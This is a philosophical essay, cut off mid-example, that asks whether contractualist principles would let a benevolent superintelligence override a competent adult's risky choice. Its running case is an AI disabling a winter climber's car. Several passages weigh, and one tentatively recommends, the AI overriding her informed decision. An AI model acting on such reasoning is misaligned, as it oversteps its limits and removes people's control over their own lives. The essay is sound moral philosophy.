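# Contractualism and paternalism by a superintelligence: which rules of intervention no one could reasonably reject

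## The contractualist test and the meaning of paternalism

Contractualism is a theory of what makes actions wrong. In its best-known version, which the philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if it violates principles that no one could reasonably reject. Paternalism is interfering with a person, or putting one's own judgement in place of hers, for her own good and without her consent. The usual examples are doctors who hide a diagnosis and states that make motorcyclists wear helmets. A superintelligence, meaning an AI system that reasons and predicts far better than any human in nearly every field, could treat almost anyone paternalistically, and with much better grounds for its judgements than doctors or states have.

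Suppose a healthy adult plans to climb a mountain alone in winter. She is trained, has read the avalanche reports, is not depressed, and is not being pushed into it by anyone. No one depends on her, and no rescue party will go out after her. A superintelligence that wishes her well, and whose forecasts are very rarely wrong, predicts with high confidence that she will die on the descent. It tells her this, and she still decides to go. May it stop her, for example by disabling her car?

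### How the test runs

In the 1998 wording, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* quotes, the test is whether anyone could reasonably reject principles for "the general regulation of behaviour" "as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement". A principle, or rule, is a general statement that certain considerations are sufficient reason to act in a certain way in certain circumstances.

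For Scanlon, morality rests on facts about people's reasons for accepting or rejecting rules. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, a paper he presented in 2025, he somewhat regrets the name "contractualism" because it suggests that morality rests on an actual or hypothetical agreement. Contractarianism is a different theory, which holds that morality is what self-interested parties would agree to for mutual advantage. The contractualist test also doesn't depend on what people actually accept. Jussi Suikkanen points out in *Contractualism* that some people are so modest that they accept bad treatment without complaint. If their acceptance settled the matter, treating them badly would be all right, but they *could* reasonably reject the rule that allows it, whether or not they do.

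To run the test on the climber, we can start with a rule that lets the superintelligence prevent a competent adult from doing something when it predicts with high confidence that she will die of it. The obvious alternative lets it only warn her. Serious candidates would carry conditions and exceptions, but these two rules are enough to show how the test works. We then list the standpoints, which are the positions a person may occupy when people generally live under one rule or the other, and the objection a person in each standpoint would have.

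| Rule | Standpoint | Objection to the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May stop her | The AI stops her, and she would have died | She loses the climb, and the say over what she does with her own body |
| May stop her | The AI stops her, and she would have lived | The same loss, with nothing gained by it |
| May stop her | The AI never stops her, but it could | She cannot count on being free to carry out any dangerous plan |
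| May only warn | She goes and dies | She loses her life when someone could easily have saved it |
| May only warn | She goes and lives | None to speak of |

The entries in the last column are generic reasons, which anyone in that standpoint would have, whatever her individual tastes. Suikkanen's examples are bodily harm, being unable to rely on other people's assurances, and having no control over what happens to one's body. The objection is therefore equally strong whether this particular woman has dreamed of the mountain since she was nine or is secretly relieved to find the car dead. A drawback of this approach is that a rule may rest on reasons that some of the people it covers do not share, and a superintelligence that knows each person intimately could often tell who those people are.

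The test excludes two kinds of objection. The first is "stopping me would be wrong", since the test is meant to explain wrongness. Scanlon makes the same point about rights. Saying that someone has a right to his organs does not explain why he may keep them when others need them. This matters for paternalism because the climber's most natural objection is "it's my life". She is entitled to say it, but she then has to explain what she wants that control for. Scanlon's account sorts the reasons for wanting to choose into three kinds: instrumental (getting what one wants), demonstrative (expressing oneself in the result) and symbolic (having the standing of a competent person). The second excluded kind is an objection on behalf of a group, since each person may object only on her own behalf.

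The last step is to compare the strongest objection that any single person has to each rule. If a rule puts a burden on me, but every alternative would put a greater burden on somebody else, I cannot reasonably reject it. The rule that survives is the one whose strongest objection is weaker than the strongest objection to any other rule.

Scanlon's test applies to rules, so it isn't enough to compare the effects of one act on one day, as one might on a quick reading of the table. On that reading, the rule that only allows warnings is rejected because dying is worse than missing a climb, and the superintelligence may disable the climber's car.

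### Why rules and not single acts

Derek Parfit, one of Scanlon's closest critics, described a case in which Grey could give White an organ. Grey would lose a few years of life and White would gain many more. If we compare only these two burdens, Grey seems obliged to give up the organ, which hardly anyone believes. Scanlon replies that Parfit has counted only the effects of this one transfer. Under a rule that let people demand organs whenever they would benefit more, nobody could count on keeping any organ, including the one White had just received, because someone with a better claim might always turn up. Given these general effects, White's reason for rejecting a rule that lets Grey keep his organ is much weaker than it looked. Scanlon thinks it is insufficient, though he allows that others may dispute this.

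Two general effects of a rule matter in the climber's case. The first is that small harms can add up over one person's life. Suikkanen imagines an act that is mildly amusing to do to others and harms them trivially each time, but seriously if it keeps happening to the same person. A single act seems too minor to object to, but a rule permitting such acts does not. Likewise, one cancelled climb is a modest loss, but a rule that permits stopping the climber's dangerous choices would also cover motorcycling, free diving and volunteering in a war zone, for the rest of her life.

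The other effect is on what Scanlon, following John Stuart Mill, calls security, which is justified confidence that certain interventions will not happen. In his example of privacy, people have reason to want nobody to enter their house uninvited, and a further reason to want to be able to rely on this. For Scanlon, the relevant way to rely on it is to know that others accept principles against entering uninvited. A climber whom the superintelligence has left alone for forty years, only because it happened never to see cause to intervene, has still lacked security.

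None of this shows that the rule permitting intervention fails. Security also counts in its favor, since people have reason to want to be able to rely on rescue. Scanlon accepts the usual verdict on the stranger drowning in a pond, that a passer-by must pull her out because the burden is small and the victim has a strong reason to want such a requirement. He also thinks that most rules are only schemas, which hold "normally" and leave room for exceptions. The way to assess an exception is to ask how much it would damage the security that the rule provides. If human officials could stop people whenever death seemed nearly certain, they would be wrong often enough to make every risky plan insecure. A reliable predictor could keep the exception narrow, which would do less damage to security. So this familiar argument against paternalism is weaker against a superintelligence than against a health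 ministry.

### "Reasonable" and "rational"

It can be rational to reject almost anything, in the sense that doing so serves one's own aims. A very cautious person who never goes near a mountain might want the strictest possible guardian for everybody, since she would give up nothing and it might one day save her. Her rejection of a more permissive rule would then be rational, but it might not be reasonable.

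Scanlon uses "reasonable" to mean what a person has sufficient reason to do, given considerations that the context fixes. For instance, it is reasonable to believe something if one has sufficient reason to believe it on the information one has. In the moral case, the considerations are each person's reasons for wanting her life to go one way or another under a rule, and the fact that everyone else has such reasons too. Everson (2007), in *A Unified Moral Terrain?*, quotes the passage from Scanlon's 1998 book that connects these considerations, in which people are looking for principles "that others, insofar as they too have this aim, could not reasonably reject". The cautious person shares that aim if she is reasoning morally at all, so she has to take into account what her guardian would do to climbers.

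A utilitarian could also use the word "reasonable." Utilitarianism holds that the right act or rule is the one that produces the most total well-being. Stephen Darwall, in *Contractualism, Root and Branch*, imagines a utilitarian who finds it self-evident that one should aim at the greatest total pleasure, and who therefore calls it unreasonable to object to a burden that raises the total. The meaning of "reasonable" alone does not rule out her view. Darwall answers that contractualism starts from people's equal standing to demand justifications from one another, and that a higher total alone does not justify a burden to someone with that standing. If he is right, a superintelligence answering the climber's objection would have to show that it took her reasons as seriously as anyone else's when it adopted its rule, and showing her the calculation would not be enough.

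Scanlon himself points out a drawback of the idea, which is that judgements about whether a reason is sufficient can be less clear than the moral verdicts they are supposed to explain. For example, it seems obvious that Grey may keep his organ, but much less obvious how to weigh secure possession of one's own organs against the ability to claim other people's. He also allows that some questions about reasons, and so some moral questions, may have no determinate answer.

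### No adding up

Scanlon's best-known example of comparing objections one person at a time involves a technician who is in great pain in a television transmitter room. The only way to help him is to interrupt a match that a vast audience is watching, and each viewer would lose a little enjoyment. The 1998 theory does not add these losses together, because only individuals can object, and no viewer's objection is nearly as strong as the technician's.

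Scanlon has since revised part of this view. Comparing reasons strictly one against one gives odd results when a boat can reach either one stranger on a rock or five on another, since all six have the same reason to want rescue. In the 2025 paper he still holds that only a single individual's own reason can be grounds for rejecting a rule, but that individual must now consider the reasons of everyone on the other side, which can add up against her rejection. The lone stranger therefore cannot reasonably reject a rule that sends the boat to the five. The argument works neatly only when the stakes are of the same kind. Scanlon says he knows of no satisfactory general account of when many lesser burdens outweigh a few greater ones.

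The revision matters for an AI that would apply its rule to millions of people. Suppose a rule permitting intervention saves a thousand climbers for every one it stops by mistake. Under the 1998 version, we compare the objection of the climber stopped by mistake with the claim of each saved climber separately, while under the 2025 version we compare it with all thousand claims together. Under neither version could a million people who feel slightly easier knowing that climbers are safe combine that feeling into grounds for rejecting a rule that leaves climbers alone.

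A contractualist tests a rule by asking whether any individual has sufficient reason of her own to reject it. Her reasons may include how the rule treats her as well as how much it reduces her well-being. A utilitarian would instead choose the rule by adding up its effects on everyone's well-being, so enough small benefits could in principle justify any burden on one person.

### What counts as paternalism

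Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, defines an act or omission as paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, lacks her consent, and is motivated only by the belief that it will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her interests, values or good. Disabling the climber's car meets all three conditions. So does lying to her about the weather, because Dworkin counts lying, and withholding information a person has a right to, as interference.

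Dworkin finds the interference condition hard to apply. He describes a wife who hides her sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal. She acts for his good and without his consent, but it is unclear whether hiding her own pills limits his liberty. A superintelligence could keep nearly all its interventions in this grey area. It could decline to plan the climber's route, mention to an old friend of hers that this would be a good weekend to visit, or list the summer expeditions first when she searches for guides. None of these clearly limits her liberty, because she has no right to its help with the route, the friend is free to visit, and every climb is still on the list.

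The philosopher Seana Shiffrin's definition of paternalism covers these cases. On her account, one party acts paternalistically when it substitutes its own judgement or agency for another's, on a matter that is properly the other's to control, because it regards its own as superior. It need not use force or remove any options. When the AI refuses to plan the route because it has decided that she ought not to go, it substitutes its judgement for hers, which it would not do if it refused because it was busy. The definition also includes conduct that is not motivated by the person's welfare, though a benevolent AI that acts because it thinks its judgement superior will usually be acting for her welfare too.

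Mark Schroeder (2020), in *Treating like a child*, also finds Dworkin's account too narrow. He considers a parent paternalistic for offering children dessert if they finish their vegetables, even though the offer interferes with nothing and the children welcome it. He finds the account too broad as well, because he doesn't think someone is a paternalist if they interfere for another person's benefit only to win a bet about whether she will end up better off. Schroeder's own account centres on a concern that, without influence, the person will choose badly. He cites the political philosopher Jonathan Quong, who describes paternalism as resting on a "negative judgement about the ability of others to run their own lives".

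That phrase fits a superintelligence awkwardly. It may think the climber a better judge of mountains than any other human alive and still know that its own forecast is better. On Quong's description, it is unclear whether it thinks badly of her at all. It clearly meets Shiffrin's comparative condition, since it would be right to regard its judgement as superior to almost anyone's on almost any subject. On Shiffrin's account, whether it treats the climber with respect or paternalistically therefore depends on how it uses that advantage. Telling her the forecast helps her judge for herself, whereas acting on the forecast in her place replaces her judgement with its own.

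### Soft and hard, means and ends

Soft paternalism permits intervention only when a person's choice is uninformed or involuntary, while hard paternalism permits it even when the choice is informed and voluntary. Dworkin illustrates the difference with Mill's example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge who does not understand the language of the person trying to warn him. A soft paternalist may hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and wants to cross, a soft paternalist must let him, but a hard paternalist may still stop him. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, separates the two kinds by whether the choice is "substantially voluntary". The law article *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws* uses the same test and treats soft paternalism as morally uncontroversial, which may be too generous when the intervener also decides what counts as voluntary.

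A separate distinction concerns what the paternalist thinks the person has got wrong. Means paternalism corrects the way she pursues her own ends, as when someone who cares more about safety than comfort has to wear a seat belt. Ends paternalism overrides the ends themselves. *Future Imperfect*, a study of behavioural economics and government, describes the second as a judgement that people have failed to assess their own ends appropriately. Dworkin's pair of examples is a man who jumps from a window because he believes he will float, and another who jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous. (Dworkin calls the two kinds weak and strong. Other writers use those words for soft and hard, so they are best avoided.)

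What kind of paternalism it would be to stop the climber depends on why she is still packing. If she believes the forecast and holds that a small chance of this climb is worth more than a long life without it, stopping her is hard paternalism about ends. If she wants above all to come home but doesn't believe the machine, stopping her is paternalism about means. It is unclear whether this second case is hard or soft, because she has heard the decisive fact but wrongly dismissed it, and so is informed only in one sense.

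### Who objects to whom?

Scanlon's test normally compares the objections of two people. For example, White wants the organ that Grey wants to keep, and the technician is in pain while the viewer wants to see the match. One person gives way because the other's reason is more pressing. The climber's case is what Dworkin calls pure paternalism, in which the rule protects the same people whose liberty it restricts. The climber herself has both the objection to being stopped and the objection to being left to die. The only other party is the superintelligence, which loses nothing by holding back, or at least nothing that anyone would weigh against a life.

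The contractualist test does not depend on what people actually accept, so the climber's own decision may not settle her case, even though there is no second person to whom anything must be justified. Suikkanen's modest people accept bad treatment, but contractualism still protects them by appeal to reasons they have and do not press. The climber accepts a rule that will leave her to die. If the reasons she does not press count in the same way, contractualism would protect her from her own decision, just as it protects modest people from exploitation.

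It is no better to treat the case as a question of prudence, asking whether the climb or her life matters more for her and letting the superintelligence enforce the answer. Scanlon has grounds for resisting this in his discussion of organs, where each person is both a possible donor and a possible recipient. He distinguishes what someone has sufficient reason to choose for herself from what she has sufficient reason to prescribe for everyone. Two people may each have good reason to strike the balance differently, and a rule that imposes one person's answer takes away the other's option and her chance to decide.

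Other people's objections also matter, because a rule about climbers governs many climbers. The rule would save some of them and needlessly stop others. How their objections compare depends partly on whether anyone can tell in advance who would be saved and who would be stopped needlessly.

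## Reasons to want one's own choice to decide

If the superintelligence disables the climber's car, she loses the say over what she does that weekend. The strength of her objection depends on why she had reason to want that say. *The Significance of Choice* (Scanlon 1986) starts from the observation that it is often good for a person if what happens depends on how she responds to a set of alternatives. This is not itself a moral claim, but it enters moral argument when someone cites it as a reason against a rule that would take the choice away from her.

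### Three kinds of value

Scanlon's plainest example is ordering from a restaurant menu. He wants to choose for himself because he will then probably get food he likes. This instrumental value is conditional, because his choice is a poor guide to what he will enjoy if he is drunk, doesn't know the cuisine, or is too eager to show off his French. It is also relative to how well the alternatives would work. At an exotic restaurant with sophisticated friends, he may eat better if one of them orders.

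On his anniversary, by contrast, he wants to choose his wife's present himself, although she would more reliably get something she likes if she picked it. A present he has chosen reflects his memory of her tastes, his imagination and the time he gave to it. He also finds this demonstrative value in furnishing his apartment and writing his own lectures, even if a decorator or a talented graduate student would do these things better, and he feels it more strongly about his career and how he lives. Demonstrative value can also be negative. If a friend and a stranger want the same job, he might prefer that somebody else decide, so that the result does not look like his judgment of the friend. Scanlon (2013), in *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, adds the example of the mother in *Sophie's Choice*, whom a guard forces to choose which of her children will live. It would have been better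 for her if the guard had chosen, since nobody could then take the result as a sign that she loved one child more.

Scanlon's example of the sophisticated friends also illustrates symbolic value. They would order a better dinner than he would, but he might still order for himself to avoid admitting in public how little he knows about food and wine. When people normally make a kind of choice for themselves unless they are incompetent, losing that choice marks a person as incompetent. Scanlon later gives the example of teenagers who feel humiliated when their mothers insist on choosing their clothes.

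Scanlon doesn't claim that these three kinds of reason are exhaustive or never overlap. The climber has all three. Making her own decisions normally gets her the expeditions she enjoys, a solo winter ascent shows her skill and what she cares about, and adults in her society normally decide for themselves whether to climb.

### Four conditions for a paternalistic law

Scanlon suggests that a paternalistic law is likely to seem justified when four conditions hold: people who make the choice are likely to suffer a very serious loss; the circumstances make their own choice a poor safeguard against that loss; they lose very little demonstrative value by not having the choice; and the tendency to choose wrongly is so common that the law does not treat any particular group as inferior. A seat-belt law meets these conditions much better than a rule that lets the AI stop the climber.

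| Condition | Seat-belt law | Stopping the climber |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grave loss | Drivers risk death or serious injury | She will very probably die |
| Choice a poor safeguard | Drivers are often hurried or careless | She is calm, trained and informed, though the AI forecasts better |
| Little demonstrative value lost | Few people express anything by leaving a belt off | The climb may express more about her than anything else she does |
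| No group held inferior | Almost anyone might make the mistake | Few people make this choice |

Scanlon offers these as conditions under which a law will tend to seem justified, without deriving them from the contractualist test. But they would fit into it, because a grave loss strengthens the objection to leaving people alone, and each of the other conditions weakens either the instrumental, the demonstrative or the symbolic objection to interfering with them.

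According to Scanlon, paternalism causes bitterness when people disagree about how serious the loss is or how foolish the choice is. Those who want to make the choice may not think it a mistake, and the law labels them incompetent when their values merely differ from the majority's. Even with seat belts, some people regard a brief warning buzzer as a significant loss of freedom, while Scanlon finds the loss trivial and would rather have his choice constrained. The climber and the AI may agree completely about the forecast and still disagree about whether going is foolish.

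### What a better predictor changes

The instrumental value of choosing for oneself is relative to the alternatives, so it falls as they improve. A superintelligence that knew both the restaurant's food and Scanlon's tastes would order him a better dinner than he or his friends could. If choice had only instrumental value, people would have little reason to keep any decision that a reliable and benevolent predictor could make for them.

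However, the AI can give the climber its forecast, so its decision should be compared with the choice she would make after hearing it. If she believes the forecast, she knows nearly as much about her chances of survival as she needs to. Good advice therefore raises the instrumental value of her own choice and reduces what the AI could add by overriding it. The AI still has an advantage if she doesn't believe the forecast, if she believes it but can't bring herself to unpack, or if the AI knows better than she does what she would be glad to have done. These advantages are much smaller than the one it has over her unaided judgement.

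Demonstrative value doesn't depend on the chooser being the best judge. Scanlon concedes that his wife would pick a better present, and he still wants to pick it himself. The existence of a better chooser therefore leaves this value intact, but a rule that lets the better chooser step in can reduce it. If everyone knows that the AI would have prevented any climb it expected to end in death, a climber who comes home has shown less nerve, and less judgement about snow, than she would have shown without a guardian. This affects even the climbers whom the AI never stops. I doubt that the effect is large if the AI acts only when death is nearly certain, since climbers already use forecasts and rescue teams and still feel that the climb is their own.

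A defender of intervention could reply that death also deprives the climber of all the later choices through which she might have expressed herself. This reply is strong if she decided on the climb only recently, but weaker if she has organised her life around it, because she may then care much more about expressing herself in this choice than in any number of later ones.

### Does the insult fade when everyone is outclassed?

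Scanlon's fourth condition suggests that the symbolic reason for wanting a choice would fade if a superintelligence outclassed every human and the same rule covered them all. Symbolic value, as he defines it, depends on what a society expects competent people to decide for themselves. The teenager feels humiliated because her friends choose their own clothes. Losing a choice to the superintelligence wouldn't rank the climber below her neighbours, because the rule would apply to them too. As people got used to the rule, they would stop expecting competent adults to make that kind of choice alone.

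But a reliable predictor would stop very few people. Such narrow interventions do less damage to security than a broad rule would, but more to symbolic value, because they single people out. A seat-belt law applies to every driver in the village, whereas if one car is disabled, the village learns something about its driver. Cornell's *A Third Theory of Paternalism* illustrates the effect with George Eliot's *Middlemarch*, in which Edward Casaubon leaves his estate to his wife Dorothea on condition that she does not marry one named man, Will Ladislaw. She may still marry Ladislaw if she gives up the money, but the clause wounds them both as a general condition about remarriage might not have.

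Cornell thinks that insult is the only thing wrong with paternalism. On his account, an action is paternalistic if it gives someone a benefit and implies that the agent knows better than she does what will benefit her. It is objectionable when this implication is insulting. He thinks the implication can be insulting even when it is true, just as a stranger who correctly tells you in the street that you are overweight has insulted you. So the superintelligence could not answer the climber by pointing to its record of correct forecasts.

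Cornell also thinks that people should be humble enough to accept some interference. Everyone makes mistakes about their own good, and if his wife sometimes makes him eat healthier food, he need not object that he knows best. In contractualist terms, he says such interference may be permissible because the person cannot reasonably reject it, whether or not she consents. But this applies only when the interference implies a limited superiority, which is compatible with respecting someone as an equal overall. Interference becomes objectionable again when it begins to imply wholesale superiority.

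This limit is awkward for a superintelligence, whose superiority is general. On Cornell's account, the insult would seem to extend to everyone, so everyone would have the objection. But his examples involve spouses, strangers and governments, who normally have to treat the people they deal with as equals. It is less clear that a claim of superiority over all humans insults anyone when it is true and nobody disputes it. Chess players are not usually insulted when a computer points out a blunder, though they would probably object if it moved the piece for them.

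Schroeder explains this difference by arguing that wrongful paternalism consists in treating someone as if you were her parent when you are not. He mentions that his four-year-old dislikes being treated like a child, especially by his sister. On his view, the relationship between the two parties makes such treatment permissible, and a gap in competence does not create that relationship. If he is right, the climber's objection does not weaken as the AI gets better at forecasting. It might weaken, though, if the AI had accompanied her since childhood. Schroeder bases parents' permission on a committed, forward-looking relationship in which the parties help to make each other who they are, and such an AI might have this kind of relationship with her.

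A contractualist would still have to explain why people have reason to want only parents, or those in similar relationships, to treat them this way. Symbolic value in Scanlon's sense can't fully explain this, because that value would disappear once everybody expected the treatment.

### When the AI knows what each choice is worth

People disagree about how much a given choice is worth, so Scanlon distinguishes two ways of measuring it. Fully individualised value is the value of a choice to one particular person. It depends on how much she cares about having the alternatives, how much difference it makes to her which one comes about, how much she wants her own response to settle the matter, and how skilfully she will choose in the circumstances. It is the value she *should* assign to the choice in advance, given her values and propensities, which may differ from the value she actually assigns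 to it.

A normalised value is a rough value that people assign to a whole category of choices and treat as a fair starting point for moral argument. For example, they take for granted that choosing one's own clothes and the people one lives with matters a lot, and that choosing what other people wear matters much less, though some individuals would disagree. They also assume that the person choosing has normal foresight and self-control.

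Scanlon says that moral argument uses normalised values because it usually concerns principles and institutions, where nobody knows the fully individualised ones. A superintelligence might know, for example, that one climber lives for the mountains and that another is going only because he boasted about it at work. It could then leave the first alone and stop the second, and neither would have to live under a rule made for the average person.

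Individualised value has a serious drawback, even though it looks like a clear improvement. It depends partly on how well a person chooses, so the choices of impulsive or short-sighted people have less value for them. If the AI's rule used individualised value, it would give the most freedom to the best choosers and the least to the worst. This would sort people by competence, which is the danger described in the fourth condition. Under a normalised standard, an impulsive adult has the same claim to run her own life as a prudent one.

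The AI could also tell the climber that her choice is worth less to her than she thinks, since individualised value is the value she should assign to it, not the value she does assign. They would then be arguing about her ends again. To know these values for everyone, the AI would also have to watch people very closely, which they have independent reason not to want. Scanlon holds that people have reason to want privacy even before any convention defines what others may observe.

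Scanlon thinks that letting each person decide how much choice to have can only partly solve the problem, because people also differ about the value of having *that* choice, about the value of choosing whether to have it, and so on.

It might be better to use the AI's knowledge only to add to people's freedom. The rule could give everyone at least the freedom that normalised values support, and give more to those for whom a choice matters unusually much. The woman who lives for the mountains would get an exemption that most people would not. The man who boasted at work would keep the normal level of freedom, whatever the AI knew about his weak reasons or poor judgement. The drawback is that if the normal level covered dangerous climbs, the AI would have to let him go too, even if it knew that he would have been glad of an excuse to stay at home.

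### Why security does not depend on the forecast

The climber could rarely predict what the AI would conclude about her, which makes her less secure. Scanlon extends his argument about organs to promises, which would be meaningless if people could break them whenever someone else would gain more than the promisee would lose. He argues that anyone who relies on promises could reasonably reject a rule that allowed this, as long as the reasons for wanting security have some weight.

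The argument seems to carry over to this case, even though the benefit in Scanlon's examples usually goes to a third party and here it goes to the climber. If the AI may intervene whenever that would leave her better off, the only choices she can count on being free to make are the ones the AI would have made for her.

This doesn't rule out an exception for near-certain death. People could learn to recognise when the exception applied, and could be confident that the AI would leave the rest of their lives alone. Security depends on whether people can foresee when the AI will act, so even an AI that was always right would give them no security if it acted on grounds that no human could follow. The rate of mistakes matters too, but it affects risk rather than security.

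Scanlon adds that when others accept principles of this kind, they give us a desirable status, because they regard parts of our lives as generally off limits to them. He sees this status as an attractive feature of the relationship that morality creates between people, which helps explain why we have reason to take morality seriously, but he does not count it as a reason for rejecting a principle. If the climber objects that the AI insults her by failing to regard her life as off limits, she assumes a rule that already puts it off limits, and whether there should be such a rule is the question at issue. Symbolic value avoids this problem because it depends on what people in fact expect of competent adults.

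### Shiffrin: whose matter is it?

Shiffrin's account of paternalism has a similar problem, because it applies only to matters that are properly the other person's to control. If "properly" means that others are morally bound to leave the matter to her, the account already assumes that interfering is wrong, which is what it is supposed to explain.

In *On the Normative Connection between Paternalism and Rights*, Sheintul (2022), whose definition of paternalism draws partly on Shiffrin's, shows how this can happen. She discusses an example from the philosopher Daniel Groll that is similar to the climber's. Fatima loves loud concerts and ignores her doctors' warning that she may lose her hearing within a year unless she wears earplugs. Her friend Rob hides his car keys so that she can't get to the next concert. Groll thinks that Rob infringes Fatima's right to be the only one who acts primarily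 for her own good. Sheintul objects that ordinary presents would then infringe rights too, since people usually give them to make someone else happy. She suggests that if hard paternalism always infringes some right, it is a right against other people taking over matters within one's "sphere of legitimate agency". She leaves open whether anyone has this right.

For Sheintul, a person has legitimate control over a matter insofar as she has a claim against others taking it over. A contractualist cannot use this claim as a reason for rejecting a rule, because the contractualist test excludes appeals to rights. But Sheintul also suggests what belongs in the sphere of legitimate control, borrowing from Martha Nussbaum's list of central human capabilities: health, the body, education, play, intimate relationships, religion and some other matters that contribute to a flourishing life. People have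 reasons to want control over these things that don't mention rights, and a contractualist can argue from those reasons to the sphere.

Shiffrin's account goes beyond the value of choice mainly by adding an objection to the paternalist's grounds for acting. One can object to a principle that treats "my judgement is better than yours" as sufficient reason to take over. If Rob had hidden the keys to save petrol, Fatima would still have missed the concert, but she would not have had to put up with a friend who treats his better judgement as a licence to manage her.

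Between friends, this licence is limited because each judges better about some things and worse about others. A superintelligence would judge better about nearly everything, so the principle would permit it to take over nearly every decision in a person's life. This objection concerns what it would be like to live under the principle, and does not assume that taking over those decisions would be wrong. It also becomes stronger as the AI improves, whereas the instrumental reason for wanting to choose becomes weaker.

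### Cholbi: which power does the paternalist take over?

Cholbi's *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (2016) builds on Shiffrin's idea by dividing practical agency into three powers. Recognition is the ability to see an option as worth considering. Discrimination is the ability to weigh options and choose among them. Satisfaction is the ability to carry out what one has chosen.

Cholbi's main example is a recovered alcoholic who doesn't want her adult son to drink. She could try to keep him from ever learning about the appeal of alcohol, by steering him away from restaurants that serve it and interfering in his friendships. She could exaggerate its dangers. Or, if he had already decided not to drink, she could hide the fact that a hard-drinking friend had called to invite him out. All three plans involve lying or deception, so the differences between them should come from the paternalism.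 Cholbi ranks the first, interference with recognition, as the most objectionable and the third, interference with satisfaction, as the least. If she controls which options her son can see, she also controls what he can choose and what he will later try to carry out, whereas hiding the invitation leaves his goals unchanged.

In the climber's case, an AI that had kept every mention of winter mountaineering from her since childhood would have interfered with recognition. One that exaggerated the avalanche danger would interfere with discrimination. Disabling the car is harder to classify. It looks like interference with satisfaction, since Cholbi puts tying someone to a chair to keep her from a dessert in that category. But he also writes that hard paternalism interferes with discrimination, because it stops people from acting on ends they have rationally chosen. His ranking covers only the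 paternalism in an act, so tying someone to a chair may still be worse overall than lying to her about the dessert, because it also uses force.

Cholbi restates the ranking in contractualist terms. People have the strongest reason to endorse a principle against interference with recognition, less reason to endorse one against interference with discrimination, and the least reason to endorse one against interference with satisfaction. I think this restatement works. A person has reason to want to form her own goals, whatever morality turns out to require. This also deepens the idea of demonstrative value, since a choice can hardly express who she is if somebody else has arranged which goals she could have. Scanlon similarly writes that brain stimulation undermines the value of choice by breaking the connection between our choices and our actual psychology.

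Cholbi's other explanation is that paternalists show mistrust in people's ability to run their own lives. He acknowledges that this mistrust may be warranted, but answers that respect requires us to defer to another person's will because it is hers, even when she uses it badly. If she is minimally competent, we should largely set aside evidence of how competent she is, much as judges set aside hearsay.

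This answer relies on a moral demand for respect, and contractualism is supposed to explain such demands. But a contractualist might be able to derive it. Everyone has reason not to want others constantly assessing whether she is fit to make her own decisions, and in exchange for not being assessed, each person might accept that others will leave some of her bad decisions uncorrected. If the derivation succeeds, it matters a great deal for a superintelligence, because whether someone meets the minimum doesn't depend on how she compares with others. Even a thousandfold improvement in the AI's forecasting would bring the climber no closer to falling below it.

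It is much harder to let her make a bad decision when it will kill her. Cholbi allows that a large enough benefit can justify paternalism, despite the wrong in it. The paternalist should then interfere with the least fundamental power that will achieve the purpose. If saving the climber's life is a large enough benefit, and disabling her car interferes only with satisfaction, the AI should disable the car rather than lie to her about the snow.

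## Reasons to want protection from one's own choices

If the superintelligence may only warn the climber, she dies, and she can object that someone could easily have saved her. The obvious reply is that she knew the danger and went anyway. Whether that defeats her objection depends on why people have reason to want protection from their own decisions, and on how much protection others owe them.

### The insurance argument

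Gerald Dworkin's 1972 article "Paternalism" compared acceptable paternalism to an insurance policy. Everyone is sometimes ignorant, tempted, frightened or careless, and nobody can predict when. It is therefore prudent for people to agree beforehand that others may restrain them in certain situations, much as they insure against a fire they don't expect. Someone who later resists the restraint had good reason to accept it when she was thinking clearly.

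Dworkin had in mind decisions that are dangerous and irreversible, that people make under extreme pressure, or whose dangers they don't properly understand. For example, he favoured a waiting period for people who want to kill themselves. He required the authorities to show how serious and how likely the harm is, and to prevent it without restricting liberty if they can, even at great expense. He thought that people are entitled to take some very large risks with their lives, such as those of mountain climbing.

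The political philosopher John Rawls reached a similar conclusion in section 39 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the principles of their society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their talents, social position or idea of a good life. They first choose extensive liberties, assuming they can manage their own affairs. They then insure themselves against the possibility that their "capacity to act rationally for their good may fail, or be lacking altogether" (quoted in Grill 2015, *Antipaternalism as a Filter on Reasons*). Rawls mentions children, people with serious injuries or mental disturbances, and ordinary adults with irrational inclinations.

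Rawls's limits are stricter than Dworkin's. Others may intervene only when a person's reason or will has evidently failed. They must follow her own settled aims as far as they know them, and otherwise secure the things people want whatever their aims are. They must also be able to argue that she would accept their decision once she recovered. But her later acceptance is not sufficient. Rawls would not allow anyone to forcibly convert a competent person to another religion, even if she would afterwards sincerely hold the new beliefs. A superintelligence could often predict that the climber would later thank it for stopping her, but on Rawls's view this alone would not entitle it to do so.

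Neither policy clearly covers the climber, because she is calm and understands the danger. The AI makes better forecasts than she does, but this doesn't show that her reason or will has failed.

Choosing behind a veil also differs from the contractualist comparison of standpoints. Someone behind the veil might turn out to be a climber whom the AI saves or one whom it stops needlessly, so she weighs these as two possible futures of her own. She might give up the freedom to climb very cheaply, because she will probably never want it. Rawls blocks this bargain by hiding the probabilities from the choosers, but they then have to attend to the worst that could happen to them, and in this case the worst is death. In the contractualist comparison, the mountaineer's objection is equally strong however few mountaineers there are, and an imaginary purchase of insurance on her behalf does not answer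 it. (A real request that she made in advance would raise different questions.)

The insurance argument still gives the contractualist a generic reason for wanting protection from one's own choices. As Scanlon puts it, our processes of choice are imperfect, and people often choose the worse option, sometimes knowing that it is worse. Anyone who looks at her own conduct over many years has reason to want some protection against such choices.

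### The hazardous-waste case

Scanlon uses an example to ask how far this reason goes. A town has to dig up hazardous waste before it seeps into the water supply, and the work will release chemicals that damage the lungs of unusually sensitive people. The officials put up fences and signs, cover the trucks, wet the material down, and warn everyone to stay indoors. One man never hears of the danger and goes for his usual walk. A woman hears the warnings but is curious about the work, so she sneaks past the guards and climbs the fence. Both suffer lung damage.

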